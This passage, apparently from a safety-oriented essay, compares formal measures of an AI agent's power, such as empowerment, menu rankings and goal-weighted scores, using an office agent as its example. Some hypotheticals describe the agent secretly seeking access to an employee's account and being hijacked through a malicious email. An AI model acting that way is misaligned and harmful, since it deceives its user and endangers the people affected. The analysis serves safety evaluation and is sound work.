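Suppose an agent can either do nothing, which always leaves an invoice unpaid, or try to pay it, which works half the time. If trying always worked, the agent would have 1 bit of power.

If the agent tries to pay half the time, the invoice ends up paid with probability 0.25, so the uncertainty about the final state is 0.811 bits. When the agent tries to pay, 1 bit of uncertainty about the final state remains, and when it does nothing, none remains, so the average is 0.5 bits. The mutual information is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

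The agent can do slightly better by trying to pay 40% of the time. The probability that the invoice is paid is then 0.2, and the mutual information is 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. No other frequency gives more, so this is the agent's empowerment. If the payment worked 90% of the time, its empowerment would be about 0.76 bits. Unreliable actions therefore add less to empowerment. The theorem behind plain counting does not cover such actions because it assumes complete control.

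### Calculating and estimating it

The standard method for finding the best probabilities is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all actions equally likely. It then calculates, in bits, how much each action's outcomes differ from the average outcomes. It raises the probability of the actions that differ more, lowers the others, and repeats until the result hardly changes.

In the payment example, doing nothing stands out by 0.415 bits at first, and trying to pay by 0.208. The first round therefore cuts the probability of trying to pay from 50% to about 46%. Further rounds bring it towards 40%, where both actions stand out by 0.322 bits.

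The algorithm requires the probability that each action will lead to each state. Salge and colleagues define the channel by intervention, setting the action from outside and observing the result, because records of what an agent chooses to do can mislead. For example, if an agent tries to pay only when there is money in the account, its records will make payment look more reliable than it is. An agent can also estimate its own empowerment from its model of the world, but errors in the model will distort the estimate.

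The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. In a maze where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, there are 5ⁿ sequences of n actions, which is 3,125 for five steps and nearly 10 million for ten. If the states are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that is hard to evaluate, and Salge and colleagues say that even the approximations take a great deal of computation.

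Most calculations also fix the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the agent can't react to what it learns on the way. Such a calculation would miss the value of looking up which of two folders a client reads before saving a report. If the agent can't use that information, every plan to save the report has an even chance of success, so choosing between plans gives it 0 bits of influence over whether the client reads the report. If it can act on what it finds, it has 1 bit. Work by Philippe Capdepuy, cited by Salge and colleagues, shows how to include such feedback and that it can increase empowerment.

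### Distinguishable effects that nobody cares about

Empowerment does not measure whether the differences between outcomes matter to anyone. Klyubin and colleagues describe an animal that lives in darkness but can produce a flash that its eyes can see. If evolution maximised empowerment, the animal would keep both the flash and the eyes, even if the flash were useless.

An agent that can set a status light to any of 1,024 colours has 10 bits of choice, while an agent that can either keep or erase a hospital's patient records has 1 bit. Nearly everyone would say the second agent has more power in the sense that matters for safety.

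Klyubin and colleagues left goals out of empowerment because they wanted one measure that would suit any organism or robot. It was meant to measure how well prepared an agent is for whatever comes up. Salge and colleagues compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would prefer even with no bottle to open. They concede that an agent that maximises empowerment will not pursue a goal set by someone else unless reaching that goal leaves the agent with high empowerment. The POWER measure of Turner and co-authors instead averages over many possible goals.

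If a measure of freedom should contain no values, as Carter holds, then indifference to goals is an advantage. The result still depends on human judgement, however, because somebody has to decide what counts as a different state. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can turn a page with either hand. The two actions have the same result if the state includes only which page is showing, but different results if it also includes what the person feels and sees while turning the page.

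Their solution is to use whatever the agent itself senses. In one experiment, a simulated agent moving around a grid had a sensor with 16 possible readings, which limited its empowerment to 4 bits. From some starting points it could reach only 2.8 bits, about what seven distinct outcomes would give. When the researchers let the agent jump further, it reached the 4-bit limit from all six starting points they tried.

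Using the agent's own sensor readings is reasonable for explaining how an animal behaves, but much less so for judging whether an AI agent is dangerous. If an agent deletes a stranger's files and never observes the result, the measure doesn't count that effect. Klyubin and colleagues allow other later variables to replace the sensor reading, so an evaluator can use a record of the environment instead, but must then decide what the record contains.

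### Merging the folders

Suppose an evaluator of the office agent decides that the ten ways of saving a report are similar to each other and that no other options are similar. Menu B then contains two groups, doing nothing and saving the report, while menu C contains three. The count changes from 11 to 3 in B's favour to 3 to 2 in C's favour.

Weitzman's measure also ranks C above B, but adding folders to B can reverse the ranking. Suppose any two folders are 1 apart, saving to any of them is 5 from doing nothing, and all three options in C are 10 apart. B then scores 9 + 5 = 14 and C scores 20. With 20 folders, B would score 19 + 5 = 24, more than C. As long as near-duplicates are any distance apart, enough of them can outweigh a few very different options. Pattanaik and Xu's grouping avoids this only because the evaluator has declared the folders similar, which ignores their differences.

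The evaluator needs some knowledge of the company to make that decision. If folder 7 feeds the public website, saving a confidential report there would leak it, so the evaluator should put that option in a group of its own. B and C would then tie at 3.

Empowerment treats the folders as the same only if the description of the states doesn't distinguish between them. Since every option is certain to succeed, we need only count the distinct states that the options on each menu can lead to.

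| What the state records | Menu B | Menu C |
|---|---|---|
| Every file, payment and password | log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Whether the report is saved, the invoice paid and the password changed | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Only whether anything has changed | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Only payments and passwords | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

The most detailed description gives the same ranking as plain counting, and the other three either produce a tie or put C ahead. All four describe the same office accurately. The definition of empowerment doesn't specify which one to use, so the evaluator again has to decide which differences count, this time between states instead of options.

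Even when C comes out ahead, it does so because it has more distinct options, not because they are dangerous. An agent that could do nothing, save a report or print it would also have three groups and, if the state records printing, 1.58 bits. A coarse description can also hide danger. If the state records only whether a payment has gone out, an agent that can pay €10 or nothing has 1 bit, and it still has 1 bit if the company lets it pay €10 million as well. Recording every amount to the cent would reveal the change, but it would also count the difference between €10.00 and €10.01 as much as the difference between €10 and €10 million. To avoid both problems, the evaluator has to decide which differences between payments matter, and to whom.

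## Ranking menus by preferences

A preference orders options from best to worst, with ties allowed, so it determines which differences between them matter. Economists usually derive a menu ranking directly from this ordering. Under this ranking, called the indirect-utility ranking, one menu ranks at least as high as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's.

Suppose the office agent's goal is to get the invoice paid, and all its other options are equally bad for that goal. Menu C then ranks above A and B, which tie because ten ways to save a report are no better than doing nothing. If the goal is instead to have the report saved in any folder, B ranks above A and C. Neither ranking requires judging how similar the folders are, because a second folder is no better than the first.

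### Only the best option counts

Kreps showed that a single axiom characterizes this way of ranking. Under this axiom, if menu M ranks at least as high as menu N, then adding N's options to M leaves M's rank unchanged. As Barberà and colleagues explain, a complete and transitive ranking satisfies the axiom exactly when it is the indirect-utility ranking for some preference over the options.

To see why, call x at least as good as y if {x} ranks at least as high as {y}. If x is the best option in a menu, then by the axiom, adding the menu's other options to {x} one at a time doesn't change its rank, so the whole menu has the same rank as {x}. Comparing two menus therefore means comparing their best options.

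Kreps's axiom does not specify the preference behind the menu ranking. Foster starts from a given preference and keeps two of the axioms used for counting, weak monotonicity and the half of independence that concerns adding options. Foster replaces anonymity with the requirement that one-option menus follow the preference, and also requires that if a menu ranks at least as high as each of two others, it ranks at least as high as those two combined. Only the indirect-utility ranking meets all four conditions. Counting fails the last condition because {x} ties with {y} and with {z} but ranks below {y, z}.

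The drawback of this approach is that options the agent wouldn't choose don't affect a menu's rank. For example, if an agent wants only to get one invoice paid, giving it the ability to empty the company's bank account doesn't raise its menu's rank, though an evaluator would almost certainly say its power had increased.

*Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2013) proposes a variant that gives some credit for ties. It finds the best options across both menus and ranks the menu that contains more of them higher. If x and y are equally good, {x, y} then ranks above {x}. This brings back the problem of near-duplicates, since an agent that wants to save a report now gains from having a tenth, equally good folder to save it in. The agent still gains nothing from the power to empty the account.

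### Combining quality with quantity

In 1994, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu proposed two rules that consider both the best option and the number of options. One ranks menus by their best options and uses the number of options only to break ties. The other ranks menus by the number of options and uses the best option to break ties. Economists call such rules lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, by their second letters only when their first letters match.

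If x is better than y and y is better than z, both rules rank {x, y} and {x, z} equally. But the quality-first rule ranks {x} above {y, z}, and the number-first rule does the reverse. For an office agent whose goal is to get the invoice paid, the quality-first rule gives the order C, B, A, and the number-first rule gives B, C, A.

A more cautious rule ranks one menu at least as high as another only when it does at least as well on both quality and number. This leaves B and C unranked. Foster calculates that, with five options and no ties between them, the rule fails to rank about 10% of pairs of menus. Sen suggested a stricter rule, under which every option in the lower menu must be matched with a different option in the higher menu that is at least as good. It leaves about 15% of pairs unranked.

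We could also rank menus by the average of the two scores, but this ranking may violate even the adding half of independence. Foster scores an option's quality by the number of options it matches or beats, including itself. Suppose one menu has 3 options, the best of which scores 7, and another has 4 options, the best of which scores 5. Their averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first menu ranks higher. Adding the same new option, with a score of 8, to both menus changes the averages to 6 and 6.5, which reverses the order.

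Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, offer a more flexible combination. They rank capability sets, Sen's term for the sets of lives that people could actually lead. Each option is a point whose coordinates measure aspects of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility, and more is always better. Let D(M) be the region of all points that some option in menu M matches or exceeds on every dimension. The menu's score is

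Φ(M) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over all points a in D(M),

where v(a) is the value that the person places on a, and φ sets how much weight points of different value receive. If φ is constant, the score is proportional to the size of the region, so the person's values drop out. If φ rises steeply, the most valuable points dominate the score.

Fayard and colleagues illustrate this with three menus, here called P, Q and R, and a person who values each option at the sum of its two coordinates. P contains only (10, 3). Q contains eight options, from (1, 8) and (2, 7) to (8, 1). R contains (2, 10) and (5, 5).

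| Weighting φ(v) | P | Q | R | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | Q, R, P |
| v | 195 | 204 | 210 | R, Q, P |
| v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | P, R, Q |

Each menu comes first under one of the weightings, so the proposal turns the disagreement between quality and variety into a choice of φ. Fayard and colleagues leave how to find out a person's φ to future work.

Their rule has a more basic drawback as a measure of power. An option that is worse than another on every dimension adds nothing to D(M). That makes sense for someone who wants a good life, but it means the ability to wipe a database, which makes everything worse, would add nothing to an agent's score.

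### Several reasonable preferences

All these rules use a single preference, the chooser's own, as Sen did when he compared hopping home with walking. Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, instead use the set of all preferences that a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. This set need not include the chooser's own preference.

They call an option in a menu significant if at least one of these preferences ranks it strictly above every other option there. Adding a significant option should raise the menu's rank, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. In the folder example, if reasonable people care only whether the report gets saved, the first folder is a significant addition to {do nothing} and the other nine are not, so only the first raises the menu's rank.

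Jones and Sugden also accept simple anonymity, so all one-option menus rank equally. They prove that no transitive ranking satisfies all three principles if every reasonable person prefers some option x to some option y. For example, x might be saving a correct report and y saving a corrupted one.

1. Everyone prefers x, so it is a significant addition to {y}. Therefore {x, y} ranks above {y}.
2. By simple anonymity, {y} ranks level with {x}.
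3. Nobody prefers y, so it is an insignificant addition to {x}. Therefore {x} ranks level with {x, y}.

By transitivity, {x, y} would have to rank above itself.

Gustafsson reports that Jones and Sugden explain this by saying that people value choice for two reasons. A menu can be valuable because it can satisfy many reasonable preferences, or because it requires a significant act of choosing. If we care about satisfying preferences, we should give up simple anonymity, since {x} is plainly better than {y}. If we care about the act of choosing, adding a significant option may not make the menu more valuable. Someone may have to think hard to choose among three options, but not once we add a fourth that is obviously better than all of them.

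Gustafsson doubts that this distinction solves the problem, because we can still ask how valuable a person's choice is overall, given both reasons. His version of the theorem uses weaker principles. Suppose buying insurance and skipping it are both reasonable, but everyone should prefer free insurance to either.

- {free} is at least as good as {buy, skip, free}, because the added options are clearly worse.
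- {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, because adding options does no harm.
- {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, because reasonable people may differ over which of the two to choose.

It follows that {free} offers a better choice than {buy}, although each menu has only one option and so offers no choice. Someone who values only choices between options that a person could reasonably pick might reject the second step, because {buy, skip} has two such options and the larger menu has only one.

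A measure of power should give up the principle about insignificant options. An agent that can only save a correct report has no power over the report, but it gains such power if it can also corrupt the report, even though no reasonable person would want it to use that option. Many of the options that worry safety evaluators are insignificant in Jones and Sugden's sense.

### Options that are best for somebody

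Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a rule that counts an option only if it is the best in its menu under at least one reasonable preference. Saving a corrupted report would not count if the agent could save a correct one. But under this rule, adding an option can lower a menu's rank. In the insurance example, {buy, skip} scores 2, and adding free insurance reduces the score to 1 because nobody would then choose either of the original two options.

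A second version of the rule avoids this. When it compares two menus, it also leaves out any option that every reasonable preference ranks below something in the other menu. Every reasonable preference ranks free insurance above both buying and skipping, so {buy, skip} scores 0 and {buy, skip, free} scores 1.

In both versions, equally good options can all count. If a manager wants the report saved and doesn't care where, all ten folders are best options and add 10 to menu B's score. Puppe and Xu discuss this objection in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* and point out that it disappears if the preferences contain no ties. Somebody would then need reasonable grounds for preferring one folder to another.

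Clemens Puppe reverses the usual order of reasoning by starting with a menu ranking rather than with preferences. Puppe calls an option essential if removing it lowers the menu's rank. When menus are ranked by counting their options, every option is essential. When they are ranked by indirect utility, only the best option is essential, provided there are no ties. Puppe requires every menu to have at least one essential option.

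Essential options can often be described by a set of preferences, where an option is essential in a menu exactly when at least one of the preferences ranks it best in that menu. Puppe and Xu cite a theorem showing that such a set exists if an option essential in a menu is always essential in any smaller menu that contains it, and if removing inessential options never makes another option essential.

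To compare two menus, Puppe and Xu combine them, find the essential options in the combined menu, and rank higher the menu that contains more of these. The rankings can form a cycle. Suppose one menu contains three drafts of a report, each the best draft for a different reader. A second contains only a final version that every reader prefers to all three drafts. A third contains a paid invoice and a changed password, each wanted by a different person who isn't one of the readers. The second menu ranks above the first because none of the drafts is essential when the final version is available. The third ranks above the second because it has two essential options to the second's one, and the first ranks above the third because it has three to the third's two.

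- {three drafts} beats {invoice, password} by 3 to 2.
- {invoice, password} beats {final version} by 2 to 1.
- {final version} beats {three drafts} by 1 to 0, because no draft is essential once the final version is available.

No numerical score can reproduce these comparisons, so the rule would not work as an impact penalty. Puppe and Xu show that the rule is transitive only under very restrictive conditions. They take this as a sign that a freedom ranking needs more information than which options are essential.

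### Requiring unanimity

Foster's approach avoids such circles by leaving some menus unranked. One menu ranks at least as high as another if, according to every preference in the set, its best option is at least as good as the other's best option. The best option in a menu may differ from one preference to the next.

This unanimity ranking is the indirect-utility ranking when the set contains a single preference. When the set contains every possible preference, the ranking becomes set inclusion, because for any option a menu lacks, some preference ranks that option above everything on the menu. Between these extremes, it can rank many pairs of menus that set inclusion can't. Suppose the set contains just two preferences, those of a manager who cares only that the report is saved and a supplier who cares only that the invoice is paid. The menu {folder 1, invoice} then ties with the menu of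 all 13 options and ranks above both B and C. But B and C remain unranked against each other, because the manager prefers B and the supplier prefers C.

The preferences needn't agree about any pair of single options. Foster gives the example of Kamala, a film fan who wants dancing without fights on some nights and fights without dancing on others. Her two preferences rank four films in opposite orders, but both rank a menu of the first and last films above a menu of the middle two.

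This works only if Kamala knows her mood before she picks a film. Sen proposed a stricter test for choices that someone has to make before knowing which preference will apply. The higher menu must contain a single option that is at least as good as everything in the lower one according to every preference. The menu of the two extreme films fails this test. The same distinction applies between an agent that can ask its user what to do before acting and one that has to guess.

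Foster also extends the unanimity ranking to a complete one. For each menu, we count all the options, on the menu or not, that something on the menu matches or beats according to every preference. With a single preference this gives the indirect-utility ranking again, and with all possible preferences it gives plain counting.

For the manager and the supplier, menu B scores 12 out of 13, because paying the invoice is the only option that either of them ranks above everything on it. Menu C scores 3, because the manager ranks all ten folders above everything on it. If we describe the ten folders as one option, both menus score 3 out of 4. So the number of near-duplicates affects the ranking again once we use counting to compare menus that the preferences don't rank.

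### Whose preferences count for an AI agent

Puppe and Xu mention three ways to interpret a set of preferences: as those of one person's different selves, as those of everyone in a society, or as all those a reasonable person might have. For an AI agent, the candidates include its own goals, the wishes of its user and the interests of the people it affects.

Suppose the office agent works for the manager but secretly wants to get into an employee's account, which it can do by changing the password. The employee needs the old password to keep working, and the supplier is waiting for the payment. The indirect-utility ranking then depends on whose preference we use.

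| Preference used | Ranking of the menus | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own goal | C above A and B | How well can the agent achieve its goal? |
| The manager's | B above A and C | How useful can the agent be to its user? |
| The supplier's | C above A and B | How much can the agent help the supplier? |
| The employee's | All three tie | How well can the agent treat the employee? |

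The tie in the last row shows why indirect utility is a poor guide to danger. All three menus let the agent leave the employee alone, so their best options are equally good. But the agent, not the employee, makes the choice, so how badly it could treat her depends on the worst option on each menu. Ranked by their worst options, C is below A and B.

Ranking menus by the agent's own goal measures its expected success. If paying an invoice works only half the time, an agent that wants the invoice paid has a 50% chance of success with menu C, and a more reliable payment system would raise that chance. This ranking helps predict which menu the agent would pick. However, an agent whose goal is to do nothing succeeds completely with menu A, and would do no better with control of the whole company network.

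A change of goals can also hide a loss of power. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical education. If Bob then comes to prefer farming, a ranking based on his actual preferences shows no loss, because his favourite career is still open to him. If a developer removes an agent's payment tool and trains it to want only saved reports, a ranking based on the agent's own preferences will also show no loss. Even if the developer left every tool in place, the same training could make a powerful agent rank no higher than one that can only save reports.

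Several economists have suggested using reasonable preferences to avoid the problem with Bob. Costella objects that "reasonable" has no agreed definition, and that deriving such preferences from a person's deeper values requires knowledge that even the person may lack. Costella would instead use people's actual preferences to judge what an option contributes to self-expression. Self-expression has no obvious counterpart in an evaluation of an AI agent's power.

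Reasonable preferences also suit a user better than an evaluator. They show what a sensible person could get from the agent, but the evaluator also has to consider goals that no sensible person would have, such as getting into the employee's account. Using the agent's actual goal would solve this, but the evaluator usually knows only the agent's instructions and past behaviour. If the evaluator assumed that the agent wants what its user wants, it would rank B above C and miss the case in which the agent's access to the password matters.

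An evaluator who knows nothing about the goal could include every possible preference and require unanimity. This ranks menus by set inclusion, which leaves B and C unranked. To rank them, the evaluator has to rule out some goals or judge how probable each goal is.

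## The value of open options when goals are uncertain

An evaluator who doesn't know what an agent wants can list the goals it might have, estimate how likely each is, and rank menus by how well the agent would do on average. Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking of menus meets two mild axioms ranks them as if using some version of this method, even if they have never thought about probabilities.

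### Kreps's theorem

The theorem concerns choices in two stages. A person picks a menu now and picks an option from it later, once she knows what she wants. Her ranking of menus is complete and transitive, and it satisfies these axioms:

- Adding options never lowers a menu's rank (monotonicity).
- If adding some options to a menu makes no difference to its rank, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has gained other options.

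For example, if a manager who can send an email sees no use in also being able to post a letter, she still sees no use in it when she can send an email or pay an invoice. These axioms are weaker than the single axiom behind the indirect-utility ranking. Under that ranking, {email, pay} can't rank above both {email} and {pay}, but it may for someone who doesn't yet know which she will need.

A ranking of menus from a finite set of options satisfies the two axioms exactly when it orders them by a score of the form

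V(M) = Σ max U(x, s),

where the sum runs over a finite set of possible tastes s, and the maximum is over the options x in menu M. In other words, we find the best option in the menu for each taste and add up the scores.

The proof constructs the tastes from the ranking. A menu is closed if adding any missing option would raise its rank. Any menu can be made closed without changing its rank by adding every option that would not raise the rank on its own, because the second axiom ensures that adding these options together does not raise it either. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers*, compare this step to a coarse view of the world, in which a menu and its closed version look the same.

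For each closed menu, we imagine a taste for any option outside it and none inside it. A menu satisfies this taste if at least one of its options lies outside the closed menu. We set the weights of these tastes by starting with the highest-ranked closed menu and working down. A closed menu always ranks below any larger closed menu that contains it, so when we reach it, we have already set the weights of all the other tastes it fails to satisfy. We then choose the weight of its own taste so that the total weight of the tastes it fails to satisfy is higher than the total for any menu ranked above it and equal to the total for any menu it ties with.

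Suppose the manager ranks the menus that she can form from email, letter and pay as follows:

{email, letter, pay} ~ {email, pay} ≻ {letter, pay} ≻ {email} ~ {email, letter} ≻ {pay} ≻ {letter}

Apart from the full menu, four menus are closed, and these weights work:

| Closed menu | What the matching taste wants | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| {letter, pay} | Email | 1 |
| {email, letter} | Pay | 2 |
| {pay} | Email or letter | 2 |
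| {letter} | Email or pay | 1 |

The menu {letter, pay} satisfies every taste except the one that only email satisfies, so it scores 5. From left to right, the menus in the ranking score 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2.

### Why the tastes are not unique

Two tastes are enough to reproduce the manager's ranking. Suppose one scores email 4 and letter 2, the other scores pay 3, and all other scores are zero. The menus then score 7, 7, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, which gives the same order. We therefore can't infer from her ranking which needs she has in mind, or even how many.

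*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) shows how serious this problem is, using the example of someone who ranks menus drawn from three options by how many options each menu contains. Two sets of tastes with nothing in common both fit this ranking. The scores below reproduce the totals in the example.

| Taste | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
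| First set, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First set, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First set, taste 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second set, taste 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second set, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second set, taste 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three options score 4, 5 and 6 with the first set, and 3, 5 and 6 with the second. Both sets put the menus in the same order, so we can't use the person's ranking of these menus to distinguish the two sets.

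Their solution is to let menus contain lotteries. Suppose a menu offers x or a fair coin toss between y and z. It scores 5 with the first set of tastes and 4.5 with the second. Adding a coin toss between x and y leaves the first score at 5, because under every taste in that set the new toss is no better than the best option already on the menu. The second score rises from 4.5 to 5, because under the second taste in that set the new toss is worth 1.5 and everything else on the menu is worth 1. Asking whether the person wants the extra lottery therefore distinguishes the two sets.

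If a lottery's value under every taste is its average score, the set of tastes is essentially unique. The main condition that Dekel and colleagues need for this is that being allowed to randomise among the lotteries on a menu adds nothing to the menu's value. Lotteries are points in space, each taste is a direction, and a menu's score for a taste depends on how far the menu extends in that direction. The set is essentially unique because we can test whether a taste matters to the person by making a menu extend slightly further in that direction only.

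Adding the scores, rather than combining them another way, requires the further axiom that mixing two menus with the same third menu preserves their order. In a 2007 corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues showed that the original continuity axiom was too weak for this result and gave a stronger one.

Even choices between menus of lotteries don't reveal how probable each taste is, because doubling a taste's scores and halving its probability leaves every menu's average score the same. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that existing representations could therefore not separate tastes from beliefs, and proposes letting the choice of menu depend on outside information. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) develops the idea with separate beliefs about tastes for each observable state of the world.

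This limitation also matters when an evaluator weights an AI agent's goals. Each weight is the probability of a goal multiplied by how much is at stake if the agent achieves it, and the ranking of menus depends only on this product.

### Arrow's version with probabilities

Kenneth Arrow took the probabilities as given in 1995. According to Foster, Arrow held that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences", but also that a usable concept of freedom has to rank every pair of menus. Arrow's measure multiplies the best score available under each preference by the probability of that preference:

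V(M) = Σ pⱼ max uⱼ(x),

where pⱼ is the probability of preference j, uⱼ(x) is the score it gives to option x, and the maximum is again over the options in M.

Foster applies this to Kamala, the film fan who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. Suppose each mood is equally likely. A dance film scores 5 in the first mood and −5 in the second, a fight film scores −3 and 3, and a film with equal amounts of each scores 0 in both. Each film alone averages 0. The dance film and the fight film together have a value of (5 + 3)/2 = 4, because Kamala can pick whichever suits her mood. Including the balanced film as well adds no value, since she would never choose it.

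The measure violates even the half of independence that Foster regards as basic to freedom. The menus {dance film} and {fight film} rank equally, but adding the balanced film to each gives them values of 2.5 and 1.5 respectively. The balanced film is a better backup for the dance film because Kamala dislikes the dance film more when she is in the wrong mood. Foster traces the violation to Arrow's demand for a complete ranking. This demand forces a tie between films that suit different moods, and the tie leaves out what determines how useful another film will be.

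When one menu ranks above another whatever probabilities are used, the unanimity ranking puts them in the same order. Otherwise the order depends on the probabilities chosen, and Foster notes that people may find it hard to agree on them.

### A choice of goals and weights

For an AI agent, the possible preferences are possible goals, and an evaluator's probabilities for them form a goal distribution. With different goal distributions, Arrow's formula gives most of the rankings that economists derive from axioms.

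| Goals and weights | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| One goal | Indirect utility |
| One goal per option, which only that option satisfies, all with equal weight | Counting |
| The same goals with unequal weights | Weighted counting |
| One goal per attribute, which any option with that attribute satisfies | Nehring and Puppe's diversity |
| Several goals that rank the options differently | A ranking that values flexibility |

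Counting works this way because each option satisfies exactly one goal, and a goal scores zero if its option is not on the menu. The axioms for counting then become claims about goals. Simple anonymity holds when every option is equally good on average across the goals. Strict monotonicity holds when, for any two options, each beats the other under at least one goal. Independence tends to fail when one option can substitute for another, as a red car can for a blue one.

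Foster derives counting another way, by treating every possible preference as equally likely and scoring an option by how many options it matches or beats, including itself. Without ties, the best option in a menu of m out of 13 scores 14m/(m + 1) on average. The office agent's menus A, B and C score 7, 12.8 and 10.5. Plain counting gives the same order, but B's lead over C is only 2.3 here instead of 8, because an eleventh option is much less likely than a second to be the best. The smaller lead doesn't affect a ranking but would change the size of an impact penalty.

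Some rules don't fit the formula with any goals and positive weights. One is Pattanaik and Xu's grouping of similar options, when similarity is not transitive. In the meeting-time example, adding 9 o'clock to {10} leaves the number of groups at one, but adding it to {10, 11} raises the number from one to two. This violates Kreps's second axiom. If 9 is no better than 10 for any goal, it can't become useful when 11 is also available.

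Choosing axioms for a menu ranking therefore largely means choosing goals and weights. Turner et al.'s POWER measure also averages over goals. An evaluator may find it easier to defend giving theft a weight of 10% than assuming independence, and other people can see what to dispute.

### Two verdicts on the office agent

Suppose the evaluator considers four goals: saving the report in any folder, paying the invoice, changing the password, and leaving everything unchanged. Each goal scores 1 if the agent achieves it and 0 otherwise. One set of weights might reflect what users usually ask for, and another what the agent would do if an attacker took control of it.

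| | Usual requests | Attacker in control |
|---|---|---|
| Report saved | 70% | 10% |
| Invoice paid | 15% | 40% |
| Password changed | 5% | 40% |
| Nothing changed | 10% | 10% |
| **Score of menu A** | 10% | 10% |
| **Score of menu B** | 80% | 20% |
| **Score of menu C** | 30% | 90% |

B ranks above C with the first set of weights and below it with the second. C ranks above B whenever the invoice and the password together have more weight than the report. The first ranking concerns everyday usefulness, and the second concerns misuse.

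The number of folders no longer matters by itself. If we replace the goal of saving the report with ten goals, one for each folder and each weighted 7%, B still scores 80% on usual requests. Giving all 13 options equal weight assigns the folders 77% of the total simply because there are ten of them, even though equal weights may look more neutral.

Two people can also agree on the probabilities and still disagree about the ranking. Suppose both accept the weights for usual requests as probabilities, but one thinks changing the password matters 20 times as much as anything else. For that person, C scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.25, and B still scores 0.80.

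Extra folders improve the agent's chance of saving the report if some of them might be unavailable. Barberà and colleagues describe a model by Barberà and Birgit Grodal in which a person knows what she wants but not which options will still be available when she chooses, like a diner whose restaurant may have run out of some dishes. If each folder has an independent 10% chance of being offline, the agent has a 90% chance of saving the report with one folder, 99% with two and 99.9% with three. Having ten routes to the same result also makes an agent harder to stop by blocking one of them. Merging the folders into one option would hide this kind of power.

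Barberà and colleagues show that we can always rewrite such a model in terms of uncertain tastes, by treating each possible set of surviving options as a taste for only those options. But if each option survives independently of the others, the model allows fewer rankings than Kreps's axioms do.

### When an extra option makes a menu worse

Monotonicity fails for people who would rather avoid temptation. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) describe someone who wants a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger by noon. She may prefer a vegetarian restaurant to one that serves both dishes. Her ranking is then {vegetarian} ≻ {vegetarian, hamburger} ≻ {hamburger}, the same as if her dish were drawn at random from the menu, even though she chooses it herself.

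Gul and Pesendorfer replace monotonicity with an axiom called set betweenness. If M ranks at least as high as N, the two menus combined must rank no higher than M and no lower than N. Together with standard axioms for lotteries, this gives the formula

V(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y both range over the options in M. Here u is how good an option is when nothing else is available, and v is how tempting it is.

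Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and a menu with only the hamburger is worth 4. A menu with both is worth 10 − 3 = 7, because the person chooses the vegetarian dish but resisting the hamburger subtracts 3. If the hamburger had v = 8, she would give in, and the menu with both would be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

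Earlier work, starting with Robert Strotz in 1955, treated such cases as a conflict between a person's present and future selves, so removing an option never clearly made the person better off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, removing an option can clearly make the person better off, because the person's preferences over menus stay the same throughout.

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is the difference between two tastes, u + v with a weight of 1 and v with a weight of −1. Dekel and colleagues' version for lotteries allows any number of tastes with positive or negative weights. In their example, a person is tempted by sweet snacks in some situations and by salty snacks in others. Two menus each contain a healthy snack and one of the temptations. If the healthy snack is worth 10 and each temptation lowers a menu's value by 3, each menu is worth 7 but the combined menu is worth 4, which violates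 set betweenness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the axiom is too restrictive for this reason, and Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might accumulate.

Negative weights can also describe what a menu is worth to someone other than the agent. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an office agent reset passwords. On one day in ten, an employee needs a reset, which is worth €20 to the company, or €2 a day on average. On one day in a hundred, an attacker uses a malicious email to take control of the agent and make it reset a password for them, which costs the company €500, or €5 a day on average. Adding the option therefore lowers the menu's value to the company by about €3 a day. It would be worth adding only if the daily chance of an attack were below about 0.4%.

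The same option increases the agent's power. To measure power, we give a positive weight to every goal the agent might pursue, including the attacker's, so a new option can never lower the total. To measure the menu's value to the company, we give a negative weight to goals that would hurt the company if the agent achieved them. This assumes that the company's loss rises in proportion to the agent's success. A developer who reports a single number for "capability" may hide the difference between the two measures.

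With ordinary menus, however, we can't always tell from a ranking which tastes have negative weights. In one of Dekel and colleagues' examples, the same taste has a weight of 2 in one representation of a ranking and −1 in another. Menus of lotteries remove this ambiguity too. Allowing negative weights also makes the formula too flexible, and it is a substantive claim about power only if the weights must be positive. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique report a result by Leandro Gorno that any complete and transitive ranking of a finite collection of menus fits the formula if the weights may be negative. Even ranking menus by their worst option fits, with a single goal of doing as much harm as possible and a weight of −1.

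### Irreversible choices and learning

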